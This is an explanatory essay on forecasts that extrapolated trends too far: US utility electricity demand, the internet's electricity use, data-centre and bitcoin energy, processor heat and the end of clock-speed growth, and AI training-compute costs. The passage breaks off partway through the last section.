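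But the importance of price was already known. Fisher (1999), in *Due Diligence and the Demand for Electricity*, recalls that the economist Carl Kaysen suggested a study of electricity demand to General Electric in the early 1960s, when the company was still basing its forecasts mainly on economic growth. By the late 1970s several state governments expected the slowdown. GAO surveyed the states in 1979 and found 19 that made their own forecasts or analyses. Most of these expected significantly slower growth than their utilities did, and only two got similar results. Wisconsin's regulators rejected a $1.4 billion nuclear plant that spring, mainly because the utilities could not show that it was needed.

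Some states' forecasts were still too high even after they were lowered. North Carolina's regulators cut their forecast for one utility from 6.7% a year to 5.4% between 1977 and 1978, which was far above the national growth that followed. The utilities' forecasts of 1974 are easy to excuse, since one bad year was weak evidence against a trend of several decades. High forecasts were harder to excuse by 1979, when the utilities had seen five years of slower growth and often had a lower forecast from their own state.

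### Assumption drag

The political scientist William Ascher used the term "assumption drag" for forecasters' habit of keeping an assumption after the evidence has turned against it. When electricity sales fell during the first energy crisis, utility executives thought the drop was temporary and caused mainly by patriotism, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *What if Elasticity is Changing?* (2017). Years later, GAO found that some utilities still relied on past trends. In 17 of the 41 states that answered, the utilities' forecasts stated no assumption about the price of electricity, which made it hard to notice that the assumption was out of date.

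NERC's revisions are also evidence of drag. Forecasters who make full use of each year's news should raise their forecasts about as often as they cut them, because they have already allowed for everything they could foresee. NERC cut its forecast eight times in a row between 1977 and 1985. If increases and cuts had been equally likely, the chance of eight straight cuts would have been 1 in 256.

Utilities had reasons to prefer a high forecast. Coal and nuclear plants took 8 to 14 years to complete, and a company that ran short of power would have failed in its duty to supply its customers. That may explain why they leaned towards building too much, but not why utilities in only 10 of 42 states gave regulators a range of possible growth rates, which would have shown what the extra caution cost.

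### A hundred cancelled reactors

In the second half of 1974, utilities postponed about half of all nuclear projects and cancelled nine reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Twenty years later, utilities had not completed any reactor ordered after 1973, according to Gielecki and Hewlett.

The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) reports that utilities had cancelled 100 reactors by the end of 1982. These had a combined capacity of 110 GW, 45% of all the nuclear capacity that utilities had ordered. Utilities had spent about $10 billion on the cancelled reactors, including $4.2 billion on six that belonged to publicly owned utilities. In Washington State, the public power agency abandoned two reactors in 1982 when they were 26% and 17% complete, according to POWER (2018). Congress's Office of Technology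 Assessment (OTA) reports that the agency also postponed another indefinitely at 60% complete, after investing $2.1 billion.

State regulators decided how to divide the losses from cancelled plants. Some let the utility recover the full cost from its customers over several years, some let it recover nothing, and others split the cost. Even when customers paid nothing, taxpayers covered about half, because the company could deduct the loss from its taxable income. According to *Nuclear plant cancellations*, a 1983 article in the journal *Energy*, most of the money came from customers and taxpayers, who had little or no control over the plans.

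The forecasts were only partly to blame for the cancellations. Utilities cited lower expected demand in about half of them, often alongside trouble raising money, changing safety rules, or the loss of a cost advantage. The Energy Information Administration thought many of the cancelled plants would have been worth finishing, because they could have replaced power from expensive oil and gas.

Building everything would have cost far more than cancelling. GAO reported in 1980 that utilities expected peak demand to grow by 4.3% a year and planned to add 233.5 GW by 1989, at a cost of nearly $333 billion. At that average price, 110 GW would have cost about $157 billion. Hudson puts the 1989 peak at 523 GW, which was less than the utilities' capacity in 1979. To meet that peak with the traditional reserve of 20%, they would have needed about 84 GW of new capacity, little more than a third of what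 they had planned.

### The opposite error

NERC's forecasts were soon too low. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* (2004) compared its forecasts since 1983 with actual growth in summer peak demand, and found that NERC had underestimated growth in every period with data. A reader objected in the magazine's *Letters to the Editor* that NERC assumed average weather, while peaks depend on how hot the summer is. Weather is a good explanation for single years, such as 1988, when the peak was 5.8% above the forecast from a year earlier, compared with only 0.3% in 1989. But hot and mild summers should roughly cancel out over a decade, so weather doesn't explain well why the errors all went the same way.

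Regulators had begun refusing to let utilities charge customers for plants that nobody needed, so a low forecast was now the safer choice. According to Hudson, demand grew by about 3% a year after 1986 while utilities kept forecasting about 2%. When demand exceeded a forecast, they raised the next one by little more than the difference.

Demand stopped growing in about 2005, and forecasts became too high again. Utility Dive cites an analysis by the Rocky Mountain Institute, an energy research group, which found that forecasts overestimated demand by about 1% for each year ahead, or 10% over a ten-year plan. US generation is now growing again, partly because of data centres. The consultancy McKinsey projects growth of 3.5% a year up to 2040. Ritchie notes that even this would be slower than growth in the 1950s and 1960s, although it would add 150 to 250 TWh every year because today's base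 is much larger.

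## The internet's electricity: from the 1999 forecast to 2020

By 1999, American utilities had been underestimating demand for more than a decade. On 31 May that year, Forbes published *Dig more coal—the PCs are coming*, by Peter Huber, a columnist on the magazine, and Mark Mills, an energy consultant. They estimated that the internet used 290 TWh of electricity a year, or 8% of the US total, and that computers and chips outside the internet raised the share to 13%. They thought it reasonable to expect half the grid to be powering the digital economy within ten years. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article and the email argument that followed between Mills and Lovins, an advocate of energy efficiency.

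### Half the grid by 2009

The share would have had to double about every five years to go from 13% to 50% in ten years. In *The Computer and the Dynamo* (American Scientist, 2001), Brian Hayes looked for the calculation behind this forecast and found none. He also noticed that another version of the forecast gave 30 to 50% in two decades.

The slower version comes from *The Internet Begins with Coal*, a longer report that Mills wrote for the Greening Earth Society, where he was science advisor. The Western Fuels Association, a group of electric utilities and coal-mining companies, had created the society. Lovins complained that Forbes readers had not been told of these ties. Mills answered that the society's name was on the report's cover and that the source of funding did not change the facts.

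The 290 TWh was the product of at least 100 million devices and an average use of 2,900 kilowatt-hours a year each. Huber and Mills assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts and that its owner was online for 12 hours a week. They said this came to about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, but it comes to 624.

Hayes first heard the figures on television during California's blackouts in the winter of 2000–01, and George W. Bush had quoted the 8% in a campaign speech.

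### From 295 terawatt-hours to 36

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had been measuring the electricity use of office equipment for years. In *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (December 1999), Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues replaced the inputs they thought were wrong in the table in Mills's report, which added up to 295 TWh.

| Item | Mills (TWh a year) | Berkeley (TWh a year) | Main corrections |
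|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19.2 kilowatts each with cooling, not 250 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | 0.8 million servers, not 4 million; 300 watts each, not 1,500 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Measured electricity per minute of calls, not 500 kilowatts per exchange |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts, not 1,000; 7 hours a week for typical users, not 12 |
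| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | The same |
| Internet routers | 16 | 4.8 | 300 watts, not 1,000 |
| Office network routers | 8 | 0.4 | 50 watts, not 1,000 |
| Making the equipment | 29 | 6.0 | 300 kilowatt-hours per PC, not 1,500 |
| Total | 295 | 36 | |

The new total was about an eighth of the old one, or roughly 1% of US electricity. Nearly all of the reduction came from correcting the energy per device, which alone brings the total down to about 47 TWh. Correcting the number of web servers then removes another 8 TWh, and correcting the hours of use removes about 3 TWh.

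The power figures were too high partly because they relied on the rating printed on a machine, which is the most its power supply could draw. Actual use is typically a third to a half of that. Hayes added up the ratings on his own computer equipment and got 2,400 watts, although his whole house used an average of only 868. With a meter, he found that the equipment drew 150 to 170 watts while he worked.

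The mainframe figure was wrong for a different reason. Mills counted every computer that cost more than $350,000, but assumed that each one used as much electricity as a supercomputer. Berkeley's own new supercomputer, with about 600 processors, drew 150 kilowatts. An IBM mainframe that Mills cited as typical probably drew about 3.2 kilowatts. Koomey and colleagues multiplied this by four to allow for attached equipment, then added 50% for cooling.

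The error in the number of servers was simpler. Mills had taken his figure of 4 million from an article that counted websites, and one server can host dozens of them. The memo assumed five sites per server, a guess it described as too low.

Some of the other corrected inputs were also rough, and the memo described its results as preliminary. It kept several of Mills's assumptions for lack of better ones, such as the share of telephone exchanges' electricity used for the internet. But many of the corrected inputs were deliberately high, so better data would probably have lowered the total further.

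### Mills's defence

Mills argued that the 1,000 watts covered both the PC on the desk and the equipment "behind the wall" that it needed to reach the internet. Lovins asked for a list of this equipment, because Mills had counted routers and servers separately and might be counting them twice. Mills did not supply one. The Berkeley researchers examined their own network and found tens of watts per computer behind the wall, not 800.

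His second argument was that power and hours should be judged together. Many people left their PCs on for 50 hours a week or more, and 50 hours at 200 to 300 watts uses about as much electricity as 12 hours at 1,000 watts. This is a reasonable defence of an estimate for all office computing, but not of the internet's share, since people also used their computers for writing and accounts. It does not work for home PCs either. Lovins calculated from a 1997 government survey that the average household PC was on for about five hours a week.

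Mills also based his case on a misreading of a government survey. The Energy Information Administration had found that office equipment in commercial buildings, including mainframes, copiers and cash registers, used 98 TWh in 1995. Mills attributed all of it to the buildings' 43 million PCs. With so many more machines in use by 1999, he wrote, 300 TWh could hardly be wrong by a large factor.

Finally, Mills challenged his critics to produce their own total. Lovins replied, correctly, that they only had to show that Mills's inputs were wrong, but a rival total was still useful. The Berkeley group published one in 2000, putting all office and network equipment at 74 TWh a year, about 2% of US electricity. Adding the manufacture of computers and a share of telephone equipment raised this to 3.2%, about a quarter of the 13% in Forbes. According to Koomey's *Wild claims about electricity used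 by computers that just won't die*, a later study by the consultancy Arthur D. Little supported the Berkeley figures.

### The national meter

Anyone could have checked the claim against total electricity sales, without knowing how much power a PC draws. If the internet had grown from almost nothing to 8% of national demand in a few years, sales should have grown faster. Joseph Romm, a former energy official, pointed out in July 1999 that the growth Mills attributed to the internet was larger than all the growth in sales to buildings between 1996 and 1998. Electricity use for everything else in those buildings would have had to fall during an economic boom and a record hot summer.

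The head of the Energy Information Administration made a similar comparison before Congress in February 2000, as Koomey (2000) reports in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*. Retail electricity sales had grown by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and by 2.1% a year since, although the economy was growing faster. Mills told the same hearing that his method gave a rough estimate, and that much of the internet's electricity was hidden in a category of commercial use called "other". Nearly two-thirds of that category was an accounting correction.

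The internet's electricity use grew far less than predicted over the ten years. By 2010 data centres, the buildings that house the internet's servers, used about 2% of US electricity, according to a 2011 study by Koomey. NASEO, the association of US state energy officials, quotes the study beside the Forbes forecast. Offices and homes used more electricity for their own computers, but not nearly enough to bring the total to half of US electricity.

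The wrong starting figure explains only part of this error, because the growth rate was wrong too. If the share had started at 3.2% and still doubled every five years or so, it would have reached half of the grid's electricity in about 2019 instead of 2009.

Another of Huber and Mills's forecasts did fail mainly because its starting figure, their estimate of present use, was too high. They wrote that a billion PCs on the web would need as much electricity as the whole United States then produced, about 3,600 TWh. In 2013, when well over a billion people used PCs, the telecoms company Alcatel-Lucent estimated that the world's computers, phones, networks and data centres used about 945 TWh. That is roughly a quarter of the forecast, and the Berkeley group had found the starting figure to be about four times too high.

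### Forecasts for 2030

The Alcatel-Lucent estimates appear in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, a 2015 study by Andrae and Edler, two researchers at Huawei's Swedish subsidiary. Andrae and Edler themselves forecast that communication technology would use between 8% and 51% of the world's electricity in 2030. Data centres alone would use 3% to 13%, up from 1% in 2010.

They calculated the data-centre figures from internet traffic:

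this year's electricity = last year's electricity × growth in traffic × (1 − yearly efficiency gain)

In the middle scenario, data centres use 196 TWh in 2010. Traffic grows 76-fold over the next twenty years, while the electricity needed per unit of traffic falls by 10% a year until 2021 and by 5% a year after that. These figures imply about 2,960 TWh in 2030. IIR's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030* reports the published figure as 2,967 TWh, or 7.5% of the world's electricity.

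Andrae and Edler called their worst case "exorbitant", thought its cost would probably prevent it, and expected the outcome to lie between their best and middle scenarios.

Some of their starting figures were also very uncertain. The three scenarios have mobile networks using 130, 200 or 340 TWh in 2010, a year already five years in the past. They wrote that their starting values for fixed networks might be too high. Ericsson's *Global electricity usage of ICT network operators*, which drew on operators' own data, put all their networks at 242 TWh in 2015, about 1% of world electricity.

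### Six times the computing, 6% more electricity

Eric Masanet, Koomey and three colleagues gave a very different account of data centres in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (*Science*, 2020). They estimated how many servers, drives and network devices the world's data centres contained and how much electricity each kind used. Masanet and Lei, two of the five, call this a bottom-up model in *How much energy do data centers really use?* (2020).

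The number of applications running on the world's servers rose by 550% between 2010 and 2018. Data centers' electricity use rose by 6%, from 194 to 205 TWh, according to *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020). The electricity used per application therefore fell by about 20% a year.

Andrae and Edler had started from almost the same figure for 2010, but they underestimated efficiency gains. Traffic rose elevenfold from 2010 to 2018. If electricity use per unit of traffic had fallen by 10% a year, as in their middle scenario, data centres would have used nearly five times as much electricity in 2018 as in 2010. Even a fall of 15% a year, as in their best case, would have meant three times as much. The actual fall was about 25% a year.

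Most of the saving came from using servers more fully. An idle server still draws much of its full power, and companies used to give each application its own server. Virtualisation software lets many applications share one. The number of applications per server rose fivefold, so 6.5 times as many applications needed only 30% more servers.

Better chips made this possible without a matching rise in the power each server drew, because the energy needed for a given computation fell to a quarter of its 2010 level. The energy needed per terabyte of storage fell even further, by almost nine-tenths.

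Cooling and other overheads shrank as well. The ratio of a site's total electricity use to the electricity that reaches its computers fell by 25%, largely because companies moved their work from their own server rooms to very large shared sites, whose owners have more to gain from efficient cooling. As a rough check, 30% more servers with 25% less total electricity for each unit that reaches them gives a total very close to that of 2010.

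Other researchers get higher totals. The web article *How much energy do data centers use?* gives a range of 196 to 400 TWh for 2020. The upper figure comes from a model by Ralph Hintemann. Its author helped review 258 published estimates and found only two research groups with credible global models, Masanet's and Hintemann's. The 6% is therefore less certain than it looks. Even 400 TWh would be only about twice the 2010 figure, although computing grew much more than that.

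### Savings that happen only once

Several of these savings have a limit. Suppose a site uses as much electricity for cooling as for computing, so that its ratio is 2. Lowering the ratio to 1.1 cuts the site's electricity use by 45%. The ratio cannot go below 1, so removing all the remaining overhead would cut the reduced use by only another 9%. A server that is busy 10% of the time can take on several times more work, but one that is busy 60% of the time cannot double its work. A company can save electricity by moving its applications to a large shared site, but only once.

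Chips and storage can keep improving for longer, though not necessarily as fast, which is why Andrae and Edler assumed slower gains from 2022. In *New perspectives on internet electricity use in 2030*, Andrae later criticised other studies for overestimating future savings and assuming that chips would keep improving at the old rate forever.

According to the *Science* paper, the known savings could hold electricity use roughly constant for one more doubling of computing after 2018. At the pace of the previous eight years, that doubling would have taken about three years. Masanet and Lei warned that demand, especially from AI, might then grow faster than efficiency. Data centres' electricity use has risen quickly since.

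### Efficiency as the cause of growth

Mills has continued to argue that better efficiency increases electricity use. Mills (2025), in *Testimony of Mark P. Mills*, told a congressional committee that efficiency was "precisely why data power demands have risen". A smartphone with the efficiency of a 1984 computer, for example, would need more power than a large building, so hardly anyone would own one. Jevons had made the same argument about Savery's steam engine.

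Electricity use per application fell by 84% from 2010 to 2018, while total use rose slightly. This fits the Jevons paradox if cheaper computing caused nearly all the growth in applications, but nobody has shown that it did. People were also buying smartphones and getting faster connections. In any case, the sector ended up using about 1% of the world's electricity. Even if greater efficiency does raise consumption, that is not enough to forecast how far consumption will rise.

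*Digital economy increases emissions*, published by CEI, a free-market institute where Mills had been a senior fellow, sets aside the 8% figure and says that he was right about the big picture. Its evidence is another forecast, the International Energy Agency's projection that the energy used by computers and consumer electronics, including televisions, would triple by 2030. In the United States, however, the electricity used by televisions, desktop computers and monitors fell by about 5% a year between 2010 and 2013.

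### Bitcoin and the miners' income

In December 2017 Newsweek reported that bitcoin was on track to consume all the world's energy by 2020. Estimates at the time put bitcoin's electricity use at about 30 TWh a year, growing by about 30% a month. At that rate, it doubles every 2.6 months and would take 9.4 doublings, or about two years, to reach the roughly 20,000 TWh a year that the world used.

Bitcoin uses electricity because miners run computers that race to guess a number. About every ten minutes one miner wins, and in 2017 the prize was 12.5 new bitcoins plus fees. When more computers join, the software makes the guessing harder, so extra machines do not produce extra coins.

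Miners therefore earned a total of about 657,000 new coins a year, however much electricity they used. At $15,000 a coin, a typical price that December, those coins were worth about $10 billion. At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, that would have bought about 200 TWh of electricity, or 1% of the world's supply. Buying the whole supply would have cost $1 trillion a year, which would have required a bitcoin price of about $1.5 million.

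This limit falls when the coin price falls, and bitcoin lost about four-fifths of its value in the year after the forecast. In May 2020 the prize also halved, as bitcoin's rules had always required. More efficient machines do not lower the limit, because miners can spend what they save on making more guesses. Most estimates of bitcoin's electricity use in 2020 are below 100 TWh, less than half of one per cent of the world total.

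## Processor heat: chips forecast to run as hot as the sun

A processor has to shed all the power it draws as heat through a few square centimetres of silicon. In February 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, chief technology officer of Intel's processor group, warned a conference of chip engineers in San Francisco that this was becoming impossible. He said that if designs stayed on their current path, chips would be as hot as a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and as hot as the sun's surface by 2015, according to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor'chips* (2001).

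### Reactor, rocket nozzle, sun

The comparison was of heat given off per square centimetre rather than temperature. The sun's surface gives off about 6,300 watts per square centimetre. A processor can give off as much heat as a hot plate of the same area and stay much cooler, because a fan and metal fins carry the heat away.

The comparison came from a chart that Gelsinger's colleague Fred Pollack had shown in 1999. Pollack's *New Microarchitecture Challenges in the Coming Generations of CMOS Process Technologies* plotted the heat per square centimetre of Intel's processors and marked the levels of a hot plate, a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the sun's surface. The processors had passed the hot plate in the mid-1990s. The chart's axis showed generations of manufacturing technology, not calendar years, so the forecast date for reaching the rocket nozzle's level is known only to fall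 between those for the reactor and the sun.

The written version of the talk, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001), projected four trends forward. The number of transistors on a leading processor would double every two years, as would its clock speed, the number of steps it takes per second. Its area would grow by 14% every two years, and its voltage would hardly fall. The paper called the resulting power "prohibitively large for any practical application", but did not mention a reactor or the sun.

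Gelsinger meant this as an argument for changing processor design. According to IT World Canada's *Intel sees a roadblock ahead*, he told journalists before the conference that his remarks were a call to action. In the talk he said that nobody "wants to carry a nuclear reactor in their laptop onto a plane". His remedies included putting several processors on one chip, adding more memory to the chip (which gives off about a tenth as much heat as the same area of logic), and building special-purpose circuits for tasks such as speech recognition.

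### Where the heat comes from

A processor contains millions or billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Each time one switches, it charges or drains the wire attached to it, and the energy ends up as heat. The power this takes is roughly:

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance is the charge needed to raise the voltage by one volt, and it falls as transistors and wires get smaller. Frequency is how often the transistor switches, which depends on the clock speed.

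In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion, it switches faster and uses less power. The power saving exactly offsets packing more transistors into the same space, so heat per square centimetre stays constant, a result known as Dennard scaling. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) explains that without Dennard scaling, adding transistors would eventually have melted the chip.

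Suppose a new generation of technology makes every dimension 30% smaller. The table shows what each quantity is multiplied by under Dennard's rules, under the trends Pollack reported at Intel, and if the voltage stops falling.

| | Dennard's rules | Intel's trend in 1999 | Constant voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.43 | 2 | 1.43 |
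| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Heat per unit of area | 1 | 1.8 | 2 |

In the first column, power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43, or 0.49, of its previous value. Each transistor also takes up half the space, so heat per square centimetre stays about the same. In the second column, each transistor still uses 90% of the power in half the space, so heat per square centimetre rises by about 80%. Pollack gave a range of 30 to 80% per generation.

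Intel had caused much of the problem itself. Its clock speeds had risen 50-fold in ten years, which Gelsinger attributed to a gain of about 13-fold from better manufacturing, multiplied by a fourfold gain from design. Designers had divided the processor's work into more and shorter steps so that the clock could run faster. "We make big fat transistors to drive up the frequency," he admitted. The next day The Register parodied the forecast in *Chip designers vow to cool overheating Gelsinger* (2001), which extrapolated Gelsinger's own heat output and predicted that he would need industrial coolants by 2015.

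Horowitz, Alon and colleagues from Stanford, Intel and IBM later agreed that the main cause of the rising heat was the techniques designers had used to gain speed. Their 2005 paper, *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, found that heat per unit of area had risen 30-fold even while voltages were falling roughly as Dennard's rules required.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold, but a little current leaks through even below it. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they also have to lower the threshold to keep the transistor fast, and leakage then grows exponentially. In a hot chip, lowering the threshold by about 0.1 volts increases leakage tenfold, according to *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006). Lowering it by 0.3 volts would therefore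 multiply leakage by about a thousand.

Making the transistor smaller does not remove this problem, because leakage below the threshold depends on the electrons' energy, which depends on temperature. Dennard had pointed this out in 1974, when leakage was still too small to matter. By the generation Intel was introducing in 2004, the supply voltage had fallen to between 1 and 1.2 volts. Lowering it further would have increased the total power needed for the same speed.

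If the voltage stays fixed, heat per square centimetre doubles with each generation of chips, even if clock speeds rise only as fast as smaller transistors allow. Dennard and colleagues put the increase at fourfold over two generations.

The industry had solved a similar problem in the 1980s. Processors then used a type of circuit called nMOS, and their power had grown from about one watt to more than ten. Manufacturers moved to CMOS, which draws most of its current only when switching, and cut power about tenfold. A 2005 Intel keynote, *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)*, argued from this sort of history that power challenges were "neither new nor fundamental". It quoted Gordon Moore asking in 1965 whether anyone could remove the heat from tens of thousands of components. But the 1980s solution had depended on a better type of circuit that already existed, and no comparable replacement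 for CMOS was ready in 2005.

### Intel's right-hand turn

Intel kept pursuing higher clock speeds for three years after Gelsinger's talk. In May 2004 it cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, and acknowledged that it had hit a "thermal wall", according to a New York Times report quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004). Tejas would reportedly have drawn about 100 watts. Paul Otellini, then Intel's president, called the change a "right-hand turn" and said "you just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W", according to CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*.

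The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004) reported that Intel also dropped a planned 4 GHz version of its Pentium 4 that October and stayed at 3.8 GHz. A gigahertz (GHz) is a billion clock ticks a second. According to Gruener, in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, Intel's PC processors had started at 5 megahertz in 1979, so their speed had risen more than 750-fold in 25 years. That is a doubling every 2.6 years. At the same rate, clock speeds would have reached about 770 GHz by 2024, but the fastest desktop processors that year reached about 6 GHz, and only in short bursts.

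Intel brought forward its first dual-core chips, which hold two complete processors, by 12 to 18 months, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*. AMD, Intel's main rival, was describing the same slowdown by the end of 2006. Naffziger (2006), in *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World*, showed clock speeds levelling off below 4 GHz after a decade of rapid growth.

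Gelsinger's paper also contained a forecast for 2010, which makes it possible to compare both sets of numbers with what Intel sold.

| | Clock speed (GHz) | Transistors | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Pentium 4, 2000 | 1.5 | 42 million | 1 |
| Cancelled Pentium 4, 2004 | 4.0 | 169 million | 1 |
| Core i7-980X, 2010 | 3.3 | 1.17 billion | 6 |
| Gelsinger's forecast for 2010 | 20 to 30 | 1 billion | Not given |

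Gelsinger's transistor forecast was very good, but his forecast for clock speed was too high by a factor of six to nine, which is odd in a paper about the limits of power. He had helped write Intel's 1989 forecast for the year 2000, which expected a processor to run at just over 250 megahertz, and he noted in the paper how badly that had underestimated progress. He may have been reluctant to risk underestimating clock speed again.

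The semiconductor industry's technology roadmaps also took a long time to drop the trend. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a review of these roadmaps, concludes that engineers knew about the limits long before they became critical, but were much less sure whether anyone would find a way round them. The 2005 roadmap still forecast that clock speeds would rise by about 17% a year until 2022. The 2007 edition cut this to about 8%, starting from 4.7 GHz, which would still have meant about 15 GHz in 2022. American utilities had been similarly reluctant to revise their electricity forecasts.

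### How early was the sun?

According to Intel, the cancelled 4 GHz Pentium 4 had an area of 135 square millimetres. A chip of that size drawing the 150 watts that Otellini ruled out would have given off 111 watts per square centimetre, comparable with the surface of nuclear fuel rods. The warning about reactors was therefore reasonable, and perhaps a few years too cautious.

The date forecast for chips to match the power density of the sun's surface looks too early. Going from 111 watts per square centimetre to 6,300 takes 5.8 doublings. If a generation lasts two years, chips would reach that level in about 2018 at Pollack's fastest rate of increase and in 2035 at his slowest. Leakage would have brought both dates forward. The difference hardly matters, because no manufacturer could have sold a chip with a power density anywhere near the sun's.

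The actual processor of 2010 used up to 130 watts over about 2.4 square centimetres, or 54 watts per square centimetre. Heat still limited chips, and clock speeds had stopped rising. But the number of transistors had increased sevenfold since 2004, and a chip with six cores could do far more work than one with a single core. A forecaster could have used Pollack's chart to predict that clock speeds would stop rising, but would have been wrong to infer that computing power would stop growing too.

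IBM and Sun Microsystems were already designing chips with several cores when Gelsinger gave his warning, and he mentioned both companies, so the warning did not produce this alternative. The limit on heat varied with how much cooling customers would pay for and how much noise and weight they would tolerate. Gelsinger had suggested cooling chips with liquid, which can remove much more heat than air, but this was expensive for an ordinary PC.

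### Why several slow cores beat one fast one

A slower transistor can run at a lower voltage, and power depends on the square of the voltage. Suppose designers replace one core with two that each run at half the speed and a 20% lower voltage. Each core uses 0.5 × 0.8², or 32%, of the original power. Together they do the same work using 64% of the power, provided the work can be split between them.

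Adding cores also makes better use of the chip's area. Pollack had observed that a new processor design typically took two to three times the area of the old one but was only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Two copies of the old design could do nearly twice as much work, at least on tasks such as processing many separate business transactions. Dennard and colleagues calculated that two further generations of shrinking could put four times as many processors on a chip, each 32% faster, without raising the chip's total power. The chip could then do more than five times as much computing, but the calculation depended on engineers making transistors much more uniform.

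Much of the work of adapting to multi-core chips fell to programmers. Until 2004 an old program ran faster on a new computer without changes. To benefit from more cores, programmers had to divide it into parts that could run at the same time and make sure that two parts did not change the same data at once. Mistakes in this are hard to find because they may appear only when the parts run with particular timing. Gelsinger had acknowledged in 2001 that few applications were written this way.

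Some tasks gain little however well they are written, because each step needs the result of the one before. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl had described the limit in 1967. If p is the share of the work that can be split up and n is the number of cores, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/n)

With eight cores, a program that is 90% divisible runs 4.7 times as fast as on one core, and one that is 50% divisible runs 1.8 times as fast. Even with unlimited cores, the first can run at most ten times as fast and the second at most twice as fast.

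### Graphics processors

The work of drawing a picture on a screen can be divided almost completely, because a chip can work out the colour of most pixels separately. Graphics processors were already using many small, slow cores for this before Intel turned to multicore chips. Horowitz and colleagues suggested in 2005 that future chips might combine a fast conventional processor with an array of parallel ones, and send each task to whichever suited it.

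Gelsinger had forecast that a processor would perform more than a trillion operations a second by 2010. Nvidia's GTX 480, a graphics processor released that year, could perform 1.3 trillion, using 480 cores running at only 1.4 GHz. That was its peak rate for simple arithmetic. Ordinary programs could not come close to it, so the chip met the forecast only for work that suited its design.

Neural networks, the basis of most modern AI, are well suited to parallel computing. Training one consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and each entry in the result can be calculated separately. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two graphics cards made for video games to train a network that easily won a major image-recognition contest. Most large AI models since then have been trained on descendants of those cards or on other highly parallel chips.

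Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, has 80 billion transistors and runs at just under 2 GHz, about half the speed of the cancelled Pentium 4. It draws up to 700 watts, which is more than most people would want in a desktop computer, but a data centre can cool it. The chip has an area of 8.1 square centimetres, so it gives off up to 86 watts per square centimetre, a little over 1% of the heat from the same area of the sun's surface.

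## AI training compute: a cost forecast to pass US national income in 2026

Neural network training can be split efficiently among many chips, so developers can get more compute by buying more chips as well as by waiting for better ones. From 2012 they bought more chips on a large scale. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months, or about 11.5-fold growth a year. The performance of a single chip was doubling roughly every two years.

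OpenAI's series ran from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won a 2012 contest, to AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which is about 18 doublings in five years. At that rate, training would soon cost more than anyone could pay, and two forecasts estimated when.

### $200 billion by 2024

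The first came within two months. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the forecasting project AI Impacts, Carey (2018) estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. Carey set the ceiling at $200 billion, or 1% of US gross domestic product (GDP, the usual measure of national income), about the share that the United States had spent on the Manhattan Project.

For the cost of a training run to rise from $10 million to $200 billion, it would have to grow 20,000-fold, or by 4.3 tenfold steps. Carey used a doubling time of 3.5 months for compute, which means tenfold growth every 0.97 years. The price of computing had been falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so costs would rise a little more slowly than compute. Carey estimated that each tenfold rise in cost would take 1.1 to 1.4 years and concluded that, on this trend, a run would cost $200 billion in five to six years,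 by mid-2024 at the latest.

One formula in this arithmetic mistakenly treats 0.97, the number of years compute takes to grow tenfold, as the number of tenfold increases in a year. The correct answer is 4.5 to 5.5 years. With growth this fast, the mistake moves the date by less than six months.

A private company would have had to stop following the trend sooner. Amazon and Google each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development, and Carey estimated that the trend would reach that level in 3.5 to 4.5 years. Hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper would have extended the trend by another three or four years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional hearing that the company expected the trend to last five more years with existing hardware technology, which Carey called a bold prediction.

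### All of US GDP by June 2026

The better-known forecast is *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *AI and Compute* priced the trend at the rates Google charged for renting its AI chips. It measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would take a laptop about a year. On Google's chips it cost about $450.

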